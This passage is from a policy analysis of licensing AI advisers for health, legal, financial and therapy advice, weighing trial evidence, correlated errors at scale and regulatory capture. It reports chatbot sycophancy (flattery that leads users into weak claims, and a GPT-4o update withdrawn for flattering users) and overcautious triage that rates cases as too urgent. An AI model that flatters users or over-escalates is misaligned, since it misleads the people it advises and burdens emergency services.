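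The analogy with professional licensing is weakest when an AI adviser is updated. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways a device can change: its maker may update or retrain it, the model may keep changing in use, or an outside developer may replace the underlying model. A doctor's licence has no equivalent of the last case, because a doctor's knowledge is never replaced all at once.

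Two years of provisional practice don't help much if the product keeps changing. If a developer replaces its model every four months, a start-up on Cicero's provisional licence will use six models before it applies for a full licence. Most of its safety record will then describe models it no longer uses. The act permits suspension if performance deteriorates. It also confines a service to the specifications its provider submitted, so a new model might fall outside the licence. But the act doesn't explicitly require re-examination after an update, and it requires performance reports only once a year.

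Its record-keeping rule has a similar gap. A company must keep an unalterable copy of each version of its system for two years, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened to a patient. The rule exempts parts the company can't access, and general-purpose language models are its example. The auditor of our heart adviser could recover the start-up's instructions to the model but perhaps not the model itself. If the model's developer had since withdrawn it, nobody could replay the conversation faithfully.

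The FDA is considering repeating benchmark tests on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, and comparing the results with the originals. In this respect an AI is easier to regulate than a doctor, because it can retake a 5,000-question exam overnight. Innolitics has argued for nightly tests to catch a model supplier's unannounced changes. Marking the answers is the expensive part, although the FDA's paper leaves open the possibility of using another language model to mark them if it meets the same standards of independence as a human expert.

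The re-examination a licence requires could depend on what changed. Edits to the start-up's instructions might require only the automated exam. A new model might require the exam and a short return to full supervision. The old model could keep running until the new one passes, but the start-up would need a contract that lets it keep the old model that long. Otherwise, its licence could lapse because the supplier withdrew the old model.

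The FDA is also considering whether closer monitoring could justify less evidence before launch. That approach has some appeal for a product that changes every few months, because even a thorough first exam soon goes out of date.

### Law, finance and counselling

The method of examination carries over to law better than the supervision and vetting around it. An examiner could give a chatbot the papers from closed eviction cases, as they stood before the hearing, and have housing lawyers compare its advice with their own, much like the FDA's test on past patients' data. A limited scope is also workable, as Garfield's ban on proposing case law has shown. But most American states let new lawyers practise alone once they have passed the bar exam and a character check, so there is no equivalent of residency to copy. Supervisors would also have to wait months to learn the outcomes of many disputes,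 and Utah's courts have already found vetting legal services too laborious.

Financial regulators already license or register firms, and could add an examination of the software without inventing a new kind of practitioner. An examiner could give the software several hundred invented clients and check whether it recommends the same shares to a nervous 64-year-old as to a 25-year-old. Investment returns would be a poor basis for passing the software, since suitable advice can lose money for years and reckless advice can make it. The exam would also have to cover the firm's own interests, or it would miss a case like Schwab's.

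Trainee therapists discuss their cases with experienced ones, and a licensing scheme for chatbots could copy this supervised stage. Someone may use a chatbot every night for a month, so a single conversation is a poor test. Actors would have to return for many sessions, and an examiner would have to look for gradual changes, such as the chatbot agreeing more readily each time. Trials with real users could measure whether their depression improves, but participants would have to let a supervisor read what they tell the chatbot, and people willing to do that may not be typical users. Illinois's ban would rule out such a trial.

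## How much would the public lose if entry were restricted?

The loss from restricting AI advisers depends on what people would do without them. Suppose a regulator closes a chatbot that advises tenants. A tenant who then hires a good housing lawyer may end up better off. One who searches the web instead loses whatever help the chatbot gave beyond what she can find by searching. One who gives up loses all of the chatbot's help, which leaves her worse off only if that help was good.

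Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, turn this choice into a small model. Someone with a claim worth *v* can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the matter. The three options are worth

π_L·v − p, π_S·v − (1 − a)·d, and 0

Here π_L and π_S are her chances of winning with and without a lawyer, *p* is the lawyer's fee, *d* is the time and effort of drafting the papers herself, and *a* is the share of *d* that AI saves. She picks whichever option is worth most.

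In an invented example, a lawyer charges $3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a tenant alone wins 40% of the time and spends $600 of effort on drafting. Without AI, tenants represent themselves if their claims are worth between $1,500 and $6,000. If AI halves the effort, that range widens to between $750 and $6,750. A tenant with a $1,000 claim now sues instead of giving up, but she gains only $100 on average. A tenant with a $4,000 claim would have represented herself anyway, and AI saves her $300. A ban could therefore cost more per person for those who already manage without a lawyer than for those who sue only because of AI, even though the second group gets most of the attention.

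The model assumes that people know their chances. If a flattering chatbot persuades the tenant to file a $1,000 claim that has a 10% chance of winning, she loses $200 on average.

### Who goes without help, and who uses AI

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got inadequate or no legal help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In mental health, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level problems seek no professional help. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment. About 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to the Mills review, though many of the others may not need it. Access is better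 in medicine, where KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 80% of American adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year.

In the same poll of 1,343 adults, 29% had asked an AI about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health. More than half of British adults had used AI to help manage their money, according to a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey, although this includes simple budgeting. Good population figures for legal questions are harder to find.

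Most people who use AI for health have other options. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 48% of upper-income adults in a June 2026 survey used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. But poorer users more often lack an alternative. Among the AI users KFF surveyed, 19% said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for using it, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. The 19% amounts to about 6% of all American adults, or roughly 16 million people. If the advice is good, they stand to lose the most from a restriction.

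KFF found that 42% of people who asked a chatbot about physical health did not follow up with a doctor, and 58% of those who asked about mental health did not follow up with a professional. Some of them presumably learned that they didn't need an appointment, so AI probably didn't replace one in every case.

### Medical knowledge that users don't receive

The best study of the public using AI for medical advice found no benefit over people's usual methods. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

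When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than for people using the models, which implies a rate of roughly 45%. All the groups did about equally badly at choosing what to do next, getting it right around 43% of the time.

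The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which helps to locate the problem.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models gave about a quarter fewer right answers because they were talking to people, and the people then failed to pick out many of the right answers they received. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information. The models suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of these were right, and participants' choices among them were right hardly more often. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models correctly sent one to emergency care and told the other to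 lie down in a dark room.

When a patient's account is incomplete, doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The paper uses a structured demonstration, not a trial with patients, to test whether a short instruction makes newer models ask key questions first and correct unsafe plans.

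The Oxford participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or try harder. The study also used old models. Current ones are far more capable and may ask better questions, but as of early December 2026 nobody was known to have repeated the experiment using them with members of the public. Better exam scores can't show whether people would now do better, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

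Users' opinions are not much help in judging the quality of the advice either. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. One would expect this because advice is a credence good, meaning that users find its quality hard to judge even after receiving it.

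### Trials of therapy chatbots

Mental health has the best evidence of direct benefit. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks of using a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list.

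Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms among users of the chatbot, Therabot. That figure compares users with themselves before treatment, but people on the waiting list improved too. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The study's estimate of the effect on depression was 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations (*d*), which is large by the usual conventions.

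Comparing Therabot with a waiting list is fair for people who would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist or better than ChatGPT. The researchers also monitored conversations and could step in, which the operator of a cheap public app probably wouldn't do.

In a pilot trial published in April 2026, Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no intervention. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had lower depression scores than the control group on one questionnaire, with effect sizes (*d*) of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, general well-being or a second measure of depression.

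The app did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any outcome, and only 39% of its users completed all their sessions, against 62% in the ChatGPT group. But with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment was exploratory, and participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

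Older chatbots that follow scripts have produced similar gains. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than students who received only information. A law that restricts only generative chatbots, as Utah's does, would leave scripted ones available. It is unclear how much people with depression would lose by using them instead of generative chatbots, because the trials recruited different people and ran for only a few weeks.

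### More people in court, but few wins

Legal AI has coincided with more people going to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the paper can't prove AI caused the increase.

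Zhang and colleagues use prisoners, who mostly can't use chatbots, as a comparison group. Self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions in the same districts, or by 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier upward trend. AI seems a likely cause of much of the increase, although something else may have changed for people outside prison after 2022. Household spending on legal services also held up, which suggests that many of the new litigants would otherwise have dropped their claims.

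People who use AI to go to court without a lawyer do not necessarily win. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for complaints whose vocabulary and sentence patterns resembled AI writing. These complaints cited more law than others filed by people without lawyers, but among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Few cases of either kind reached a judgment for one side. Plaintiffs with AI-like complaints won three out of 47, and the sample is too small to distinguish that rate from the others' 8.4%.

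This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. If drafting becomes easier, people will file claims they once thought too weak to be worth the trouble, and courts will dismiss more of them. Some strong claims may also have settled, and the win rate doesn't count settlements. But every weak claim burdens the court and the defendant, and the calculation should include that burden too.

It also isn't clear that the poor have missed out. Cohen-Sasson reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who got their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But filings by self-represented plaintiffs grew by 54.7%, so the number with fee waivers rose by roughly 30%.

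*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Of the posts about housing, 44.1% described a favourable result. Of those about family matters and probate, only 17.2% did, and 6.9% described harm. Nobody checked these accounts, and people with a good story may be more likely to post. Still, AI plausibly helps more with a repair request than with a divorce, because the tenant often needs only a firm letter citing the right rule.

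Tenants may also leave out the facts that matter, as the Oxford participants did. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The laypeople were worse at reporting the relevant details, although a few did very well. If a chatbot only polishes what the tenant types, an incomplete account will read well but still be incomplete.

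In finance, the most useful evidence on outcomes comes from older software. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage. Investors who had held only a few shares diversified and took less risk for their returns, while those who were already well diversified mostly just traded more. The tool used the brokerage's record of each client's holdings, so its advice did not depend on what clients remembered to mention. A general-purpose chatbot usually has only what the user tells it, and comparable evidence on whether such chatbots leave their users richer is lacking.

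### Benefits that come through professionals

Some of the benefits that companies claim for AI advice come from tools that professionals use. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) reported better results among patients who used an AI tool alongside therapist-led group therapy in England's National Health Service. Patients were not randomly assigned to the tool, so more motivated patients may have chosen it. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the tool.

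Even experts have difficulty judging AI answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with and without a model's help. The help improved their accuracy overall, but they also accepted some of the model's wrong answers. A member of the public would probably accept more of them. An entry control on public-facing advisers wouldn't affect these professional tools, so their benefits shouldn't count as part of what the public would lose.

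### What a restriction would remove

Woebot Health closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. No study seems to have followed Woebot's users to find out whether they moved to ChatGPT, found a therapist or stopped looking for help.

Better evidence comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to evade the block rose. Programmers are unusually good at getting around a block. A depressed teenager might find it harder, but she wouldn't need to if the law closed only specialist apps and left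 ChatGPT available.

Several of the rules in the four fields tend to restrict specialised services while leaving general-purpose chatbots available. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that after Illinois banned AI therapy, people there who downloaded the therapy app Ash got a message urging them to write to their legislators. The company behind Ash complained that the law had banned apps like its own while leaving general-purpose chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint seems to fit how the law works.

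Warnings are unlikely to stop people from switching. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) studied 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to GPT-4 through a Czech legal organisation. It concluded that telling laypeople to avoid these tools would make some more careful, but that laypeople would still use them because personal legal services cost too much.

Kuta and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much users would lose if a state closed therapy apps. If 80% of users moved to ChatGPT, the rest got nothing, and the trial's estimates held for these users, the average benefit would fall from 0.47 to about 0.35, a loss of a quarter. If the state also managed to keep them off ChatGPT, they would lose the whole benefit.

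A small loss to the public does not by itself justify restricting entry. If most users switch to a chatbot with much the same strengths and faults, they lose little, but the restriction also prevents little harm, and the regulator still has to pay for the reviews.

If entry controls push people from specialised apps to general chatbots, the effect depends on which product is safer. ChatMind automatically detected talk of suicide and directed users to helplines, and a law that drove people from a well-designed app like this to a worse-prepared general chatbot could do more harm than good. But a careless start-up may run an old, cheap model with hardly any safeguards, and entry controls that moved its users to a leading general-purpose chatbot could leave them better off.

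Projections of what AI could do for untreated people usually ignore all this. Multiplying the millions of people who get no therapy by Therabot's effect size could overstate the benefit, because the trial participants had volunteered for a study. Even with reminder emails twice a week, most of the ChatMind group did not finish. People who think they don't need treatment, or don't want it, may never open the app. Some users did benefit over a few weeks, but any estimate of the benefit to everyone who now goes without care is still a guess.

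### Could a gate increase use?

Supporters of entry controls can reply that people avoid AI advisers they don't trust, so a credible check might bring in users who would benefit. Trust among non-users has room to grow. In KFF's poll, only 18% of people who had not used AI for physical health advice trusted it for health information, compared with 69% of those who had. Pew Research Center found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help.

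Germany has run a similar scheme for health apps since 2020. Apps that pass a federal review go on an official list, and doctors can prescribe them at the expense of public health insurers. Patients had activated more than 800,000 prescriptions by the end of 2024. But the insurers' funding may have contributed more to this uptake than the review did, and a licence without funding might attract far fewer users.

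More trust would also be harmful if the advice didn't deserve it. The Oxford participants named relevant conditions less often with a chatbot than with their usual methods, so persuading more people to switch could have left them worse informed. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such systems with real users before public launch. A licence based on such a test would give people a good reason to trust the adviser, whereas all three models in their study would probably have qualified for a licence based on medical exam questions.

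## How does harm change when one adviser serves millions?

A housing lawyer who misreads a new statute may misadvise a few dozen clients before a colleague or judge corrects her. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, it may misadvise every tenant who asks, until its deployer corrects the mistake for all of them at once. Scale therefore leads to more cases of wrong advice, which occur together and are easier to correct.

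According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. If one in 1,000 of them got dangerous advice, 40,000 people a day would get it. But they would get just as much dangerous advice from thousands of small chatbots with the same error rate. High volume doesn't make a service riskier for any one user, but it does make the service a good use of an inspector's time, because fixing one product helps many people.

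### The same average, a different worst case

Let *N* be the number of users and *p* the chance that each gets a wrong answer. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two users' errors. It is 0 if one user's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone is right or wrong together. The expected number of wrong answers is *Np*, whatever the correlation. Each user adds *p*(1−*p*) to the variance, and each of the *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs of users adds *ρp*(1−*p*), so

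variance = *Np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*N*−1)*ρ*]

In an invented example, 1,000 tenants each ask a different human adviser about a deadline, and another 1,000 ask one chatbot the same question. Each adviser, including the chatbot, has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the human advisers err independently, about 50 tenants get a wrong answer, and almost always between 30 and 70. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that it misleads nobody and a 5% chance that it misleads all 1,000. Both groups average 50 wrong answers, but 1,000 is about 14 times the top of the likely range for the human advisers.

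Real chatbots are less uniform than this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's urgency ratings barely changed when it received the same message three times. But users ask different questions, and Bean and colleagues found that even small differences in wording can reverse the advice. The correlation across all of a chatbot's users is therefore probably well below 1. The table shows how much a small correlation matters when *p* is 5%.

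| Correlation (*ρ*) | Standard deviation with 1,000 users (average 50 errors) | Standard deviation with 1 million users (average 50,000 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 218 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 21,800 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 68,900 |
| 1 | 218 | 217,900 |

If a million errors are independent, their total is almost perfectly predictable, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them makes the spread of that total 100 times wider.

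Human advisers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. For decades, many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. Textbooks and training can spread a mistake through a profession, but most of one lawyer's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

### Who has to deal with the worst case

If each wrong answer in the example costs a tenant $10,000, the human advisers' insurer can expect to pay about $500,000 and will rarely pay more than $700,000. The chatbot's insurer will usually pay nothing, but has a one-in-twenty chance of owing $10 million. Both could charge the same premium on average, but the chatbot's insurer needs far more capital. Without insurance, a chatbot start-up with $100,000 could pay only 1% of the $10 million, whereas 50 human advisers could probably each pay $10,000. Concentrating errors in one firm therefore makes victims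 less likely to get compensation.

Courts would see many similar cases at once. If a chatbot gives tenants an outdated deadline for answering an eviction notice, a housing court could face a surge of default judgments, followed by requests to reopen them.

An overcautious chatbot used across a city could fill emergency waiting rooms with people who don't need to be there. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared an app's ratings with those of professionals for 2,274 adults who had walked into an emergency department. The app rated 43.3% of them very urgent, while the professionals rated 13.6% very urgent. However, these people had already decided to come to hospital, and the app doesn't appear to use a language model.

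Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that relying on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, but much of their scepticism seems right for advice too. The tenant in the example faces a 5% risk whether she uses the chatbot or a human adviser, so the correlation between the chatbot's errors gives her little reason to prefer either. That correlation matters mainly to the institutions that deal with everyone's errors, and to victims if the firm can't pay them.

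### Do rival chatbots make different mistakes?

If chatbots from different companies failed on different questions, competition would spread the risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly stated a link between the models.

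Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge this finding in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they reanalysed the same data and allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. They warn, however, that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because questions in a blind spot shared by all the models in a sample will look hard.

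Whatever causes chatbots to share errors, a tenant who asks a second one for another opinion will often get the same mistake. The cause matters more when comparing AI with people, because if the shared errors come from hard questions, human advisers may get many of those questions wrong too.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models. Even after controlling for wrong answers that most models tend to give, pairs of models shared more errors than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common, as measured by a file-compression program. A regulator could therefore find chatbots that fail somewhat independently, but could not reliably identify them by company name.

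Asking several chatbots and following the majority helps only a little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a vote of 12 models scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3%. Voting can't remove the errors that most models share, but it would still help someone who had picked a chatbot blindly, since the average model in the Colombian test scored only about 75%.

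Chatbots from different companies can also err in the same direction. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots from eight companies, and every one tended to rate cases as more urgent than they were. Of 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent. A mental health service that received too many referrals because of one company's chatbot would get little relief if its patients switched to another company's.

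### How often are chatbots wrong?

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes how researchers wrote 60 medical scenarios and put each to the product in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was. In 51.6% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. Its suicide alerts also appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they would harm themselves.

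OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT for health, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a more detailed reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the 51.6% represents 33 of 64 answers, all to four scenarios about asthma or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33.

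They then put those four scenarios to six other models. The under-triage rate was 17% when the models had to choose a letter, as in the original test, but 50% when they answered patient-style messages in ordinary prose. The rate was 21% when the researchers sent the patient-style messages again and asked for a letter. Every prose answer scored as a miss included advice to get care the same day, and many answers included advice to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A four-level scoring system can't record such conditional advice.

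It would therefore be wrong to multiply 51.6% by the number of people who use ChatGPT in an emergency. But the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers couldn't test it. The reply also provides little evidence about the suicide alerts.

Other tests found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered respiratory questions, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covered depression in older people. Weilnhammer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, used 112 psychiatric cases that a language model wrote and a psychiatrist checked. They also cite a test of OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, on the *Nature Medicine* scenarios.

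| Test | Systems | Cases rated less urgent than they should have been |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots | 5.5% |
| High-risk respiratory cases | ChatGPT-5.5; Gemini 3.5 Flash; Grok 4.1 | 8%; 16%; 22% |
| Depression in older people, all cases | ChatGPT; Gemini; Doubao | 10.0%; 15.6%; 22.2% |
| Emergencies from the *Nature Medicine* test | OpenEvidence | 12.5% |
| The same emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% |

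The psychiatric test supplied every relevant fact in one message, which real users seldom do. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed patients' information to 11 models in stages. Even with a brief instruction to be safe and practical, their replies included a request for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where it was needed. However, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and no reports of serious harm. The reviewed studies may have been too small to detect rare harm.

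In law, Manrique and colleagues also asked for written answers and scored how well these matched the facts in experts' answers. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1, and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. The score partly reflects length and wording, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. The models had no internet access, so a product that looks up the current statute should do better. There is much less data on error rates for chatbots that give the public financial advice.

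Fair comparisons with people are rare too. In the *Nature Medicine* test, physicians set the correct answers, so the test couldn't measure physicians' own errors. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate their psychiatric cases, and two clinicians agreed on the same case only 63.1% of the time. Some of the chatbots' apparent errors may therefore be in cases on which professionals disagree. Manrique and colleagues cite a blinded study in which 16 American law professors preferred models' short answers to those of their peers. A regulator shouldn't assume that professionals make no errors, although these findings don't show that chatbots harm fewer people than professionals do.

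### One correction for everyone

A deployer can correct a chatbot for every user in an afternoon, faster than any profession can change the advice its members give. Changing what parents heard about babies' sleep, for example, took a long campaign. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days after it made GPT-4o flatter users.

The benefit depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, it misleads 100 people a day. The total is 300 people if the deployer fixes the fault in three days, and about 110,000 if it lasts three years, as Betterment's did.

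Large deployers can more easily notice rare faults. An error that affects one conversation in 100,000 occurs about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. A start-up with 100 conversations a day would see it roughly once in three years. But the large deployer still has to check for such errors, and correcting the chatbot doesn't help a tenant who has already missed her deadline.

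Fast updates also carry a risk, because a bad one reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. A start-up that pays to use a developer's model gets the developer's correction only if it moves to the new version.

### Rules that depend on reach

A review costs about the same for a chatbot with 500 users as for one with 5 million, but the harm it prevents grows with the number of users, which is a reason to exempt small services from expensive checks. In the base case of the cost-benefit test for entry controls, the check prevented $60,000 of harm per applicant and cost the public $27,000 in lost benefit. If we assume 10,000 users per applicant, the net gain is $3.30 per user, so a $20,000 review pays for itself above about 6,000 users. If a check blocks more benefit than harm, however, no user threshold will make it worthwhile, because the loss also grows with the number of users.

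The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year and pay for independent audits. A threshold that high would miss nearly every specialised adviser. Tiered requirements would work better, with registration for every service, an automated exam for those with more than a few thousand users, and independent testing for the largest. Small services still need some rules, because bad advice from a chatbot is just as dangerous to each user whether the chatbot has 500 users or 5 million.

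Compulsory insurance should also grow with the number of people a service advises. The Cicero Institute's model act gives $3 million as an example of total cover. That would compensate 300 people at $10,000 each, which is plenty for a small service but far too little for a large one that gives all its users the same wrong answer.

A regulator's choice of what to count matters as much as where it sets the threshold. Fifty start-ups with 5,000 users each would all fall below a threshold of 6,000, but a fault in a model they share could affect 250,000 people. A developer's duty to supply evidence should therefore depend on the total number of users across its customers' services, which a regulator can add up if its register records the model each service uses. For general-purpose chatbots, it makes sense to count conversations about health, law or money, and ChatGPT would exceed any plausible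 threshold for health.

Staged release limits the worst case because a fault can reach only the people who have access so far. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic talked to a system called AMIE while a physician watched in real time, ready to step in. No conversation met the study's criteria for a safety alert. A deployer could start like this and then expand in steps. If it reviews *n* conversations and finds no serious error, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/*n*. Expanding to 10*n* conversations should then produce at most about 30 serious errors on average, whatever *n* was.

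That calculation assumes that the first users resemble the later ones. If the first 1,000 all live in one city and bring similar problems, the variance formula applies to them too. With a correlation of 0.01 between users in the same city, those 1,000 users provide about as much evidence about the rest of the country as 91 independent users would. Ten users in each of 100 cities would provide about as much as 917. A regulator should therefore ask where the first users come from as well as how many there are.

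Large deployers can also release updates in stages, giving a new version to 1% of users and comparing their conversations with everyone else's. For a service with 500 users, 1% is five people, whose conversations would reveal almost nothing, so a duty to stage releases makes sense only above a certain size.

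## Would entry controls protect the public or the incumbents?

Entry controls on AI advisers could benefit two established groups, which would want different controls. Doctors, lawyers and therapists gain if AI stays out of their work, while large AI companies gain if AI is allowed to do that work but permission is expensive. If a licence costs $2 million, a developer with 10 million users pays 20 cents per user. A start-up with 10,000 users would have to pay $200 per user and probably wouldn't apply.

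Doctors have a lot to lose from new competition. Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026), in *Physician Competition*, describe how American caps on medical school and residency places limit entry to the profession and generate high returns for those who get in. Nurse practitioners already compete with doctors for patients, and AI could add to that competition.

Some AI companies have themselves called for licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to create an agency that would license advanced AI systems. Stanford HAI warned that companies backing such schemes might benefit from them, and reported that the number of organisations lobbying on AI had risen from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Altman may still have been sincere, since a company can worry about careless rivals and also profit when they are excluded.

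Rules based on a product's stated purpose mostly burden specialised companies, so large developers already have an advantage over them without having lobbied for it. Large developers also supply many of these competitors with models. If a licence application required evidence about the underlying model, a developer could delay a rival by being slow to provide it. A regulator should therefore make developers give every licensed customer the same evidence, on the same terms as their own products.

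### What licensing has done to prices and quality

Economists often study licensing by comparing American states that license an occupation with states that don't. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that licensing raises wages, lowers employment and, on average, reduces the value that workers and consumers get from an occupation by 12%. Consumers seem to think that licensing improves quality, since they are willing to pay about $8 more for a service when licensing adds $10 to its price. Workers bear 70% of the loss, because higher wages cover only about 60% of what the licence costs them.

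The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out that this method is of little use for studying medicine or law, because every state licenses them.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on what customers notice. It examines an online platform where tradespeople bid for home improvement jobs. Tradespeople could upload a licence, and the platform took a few days to check it before showing customers a badge. The 2020 working paper, which covers more than a million requests, found no significant change in hiring between just before and just after the badge appeared, but a tradesperson's first customer review immediately raised their chance of being hired. In states with stricter licensing, fewer tradespeople bid and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

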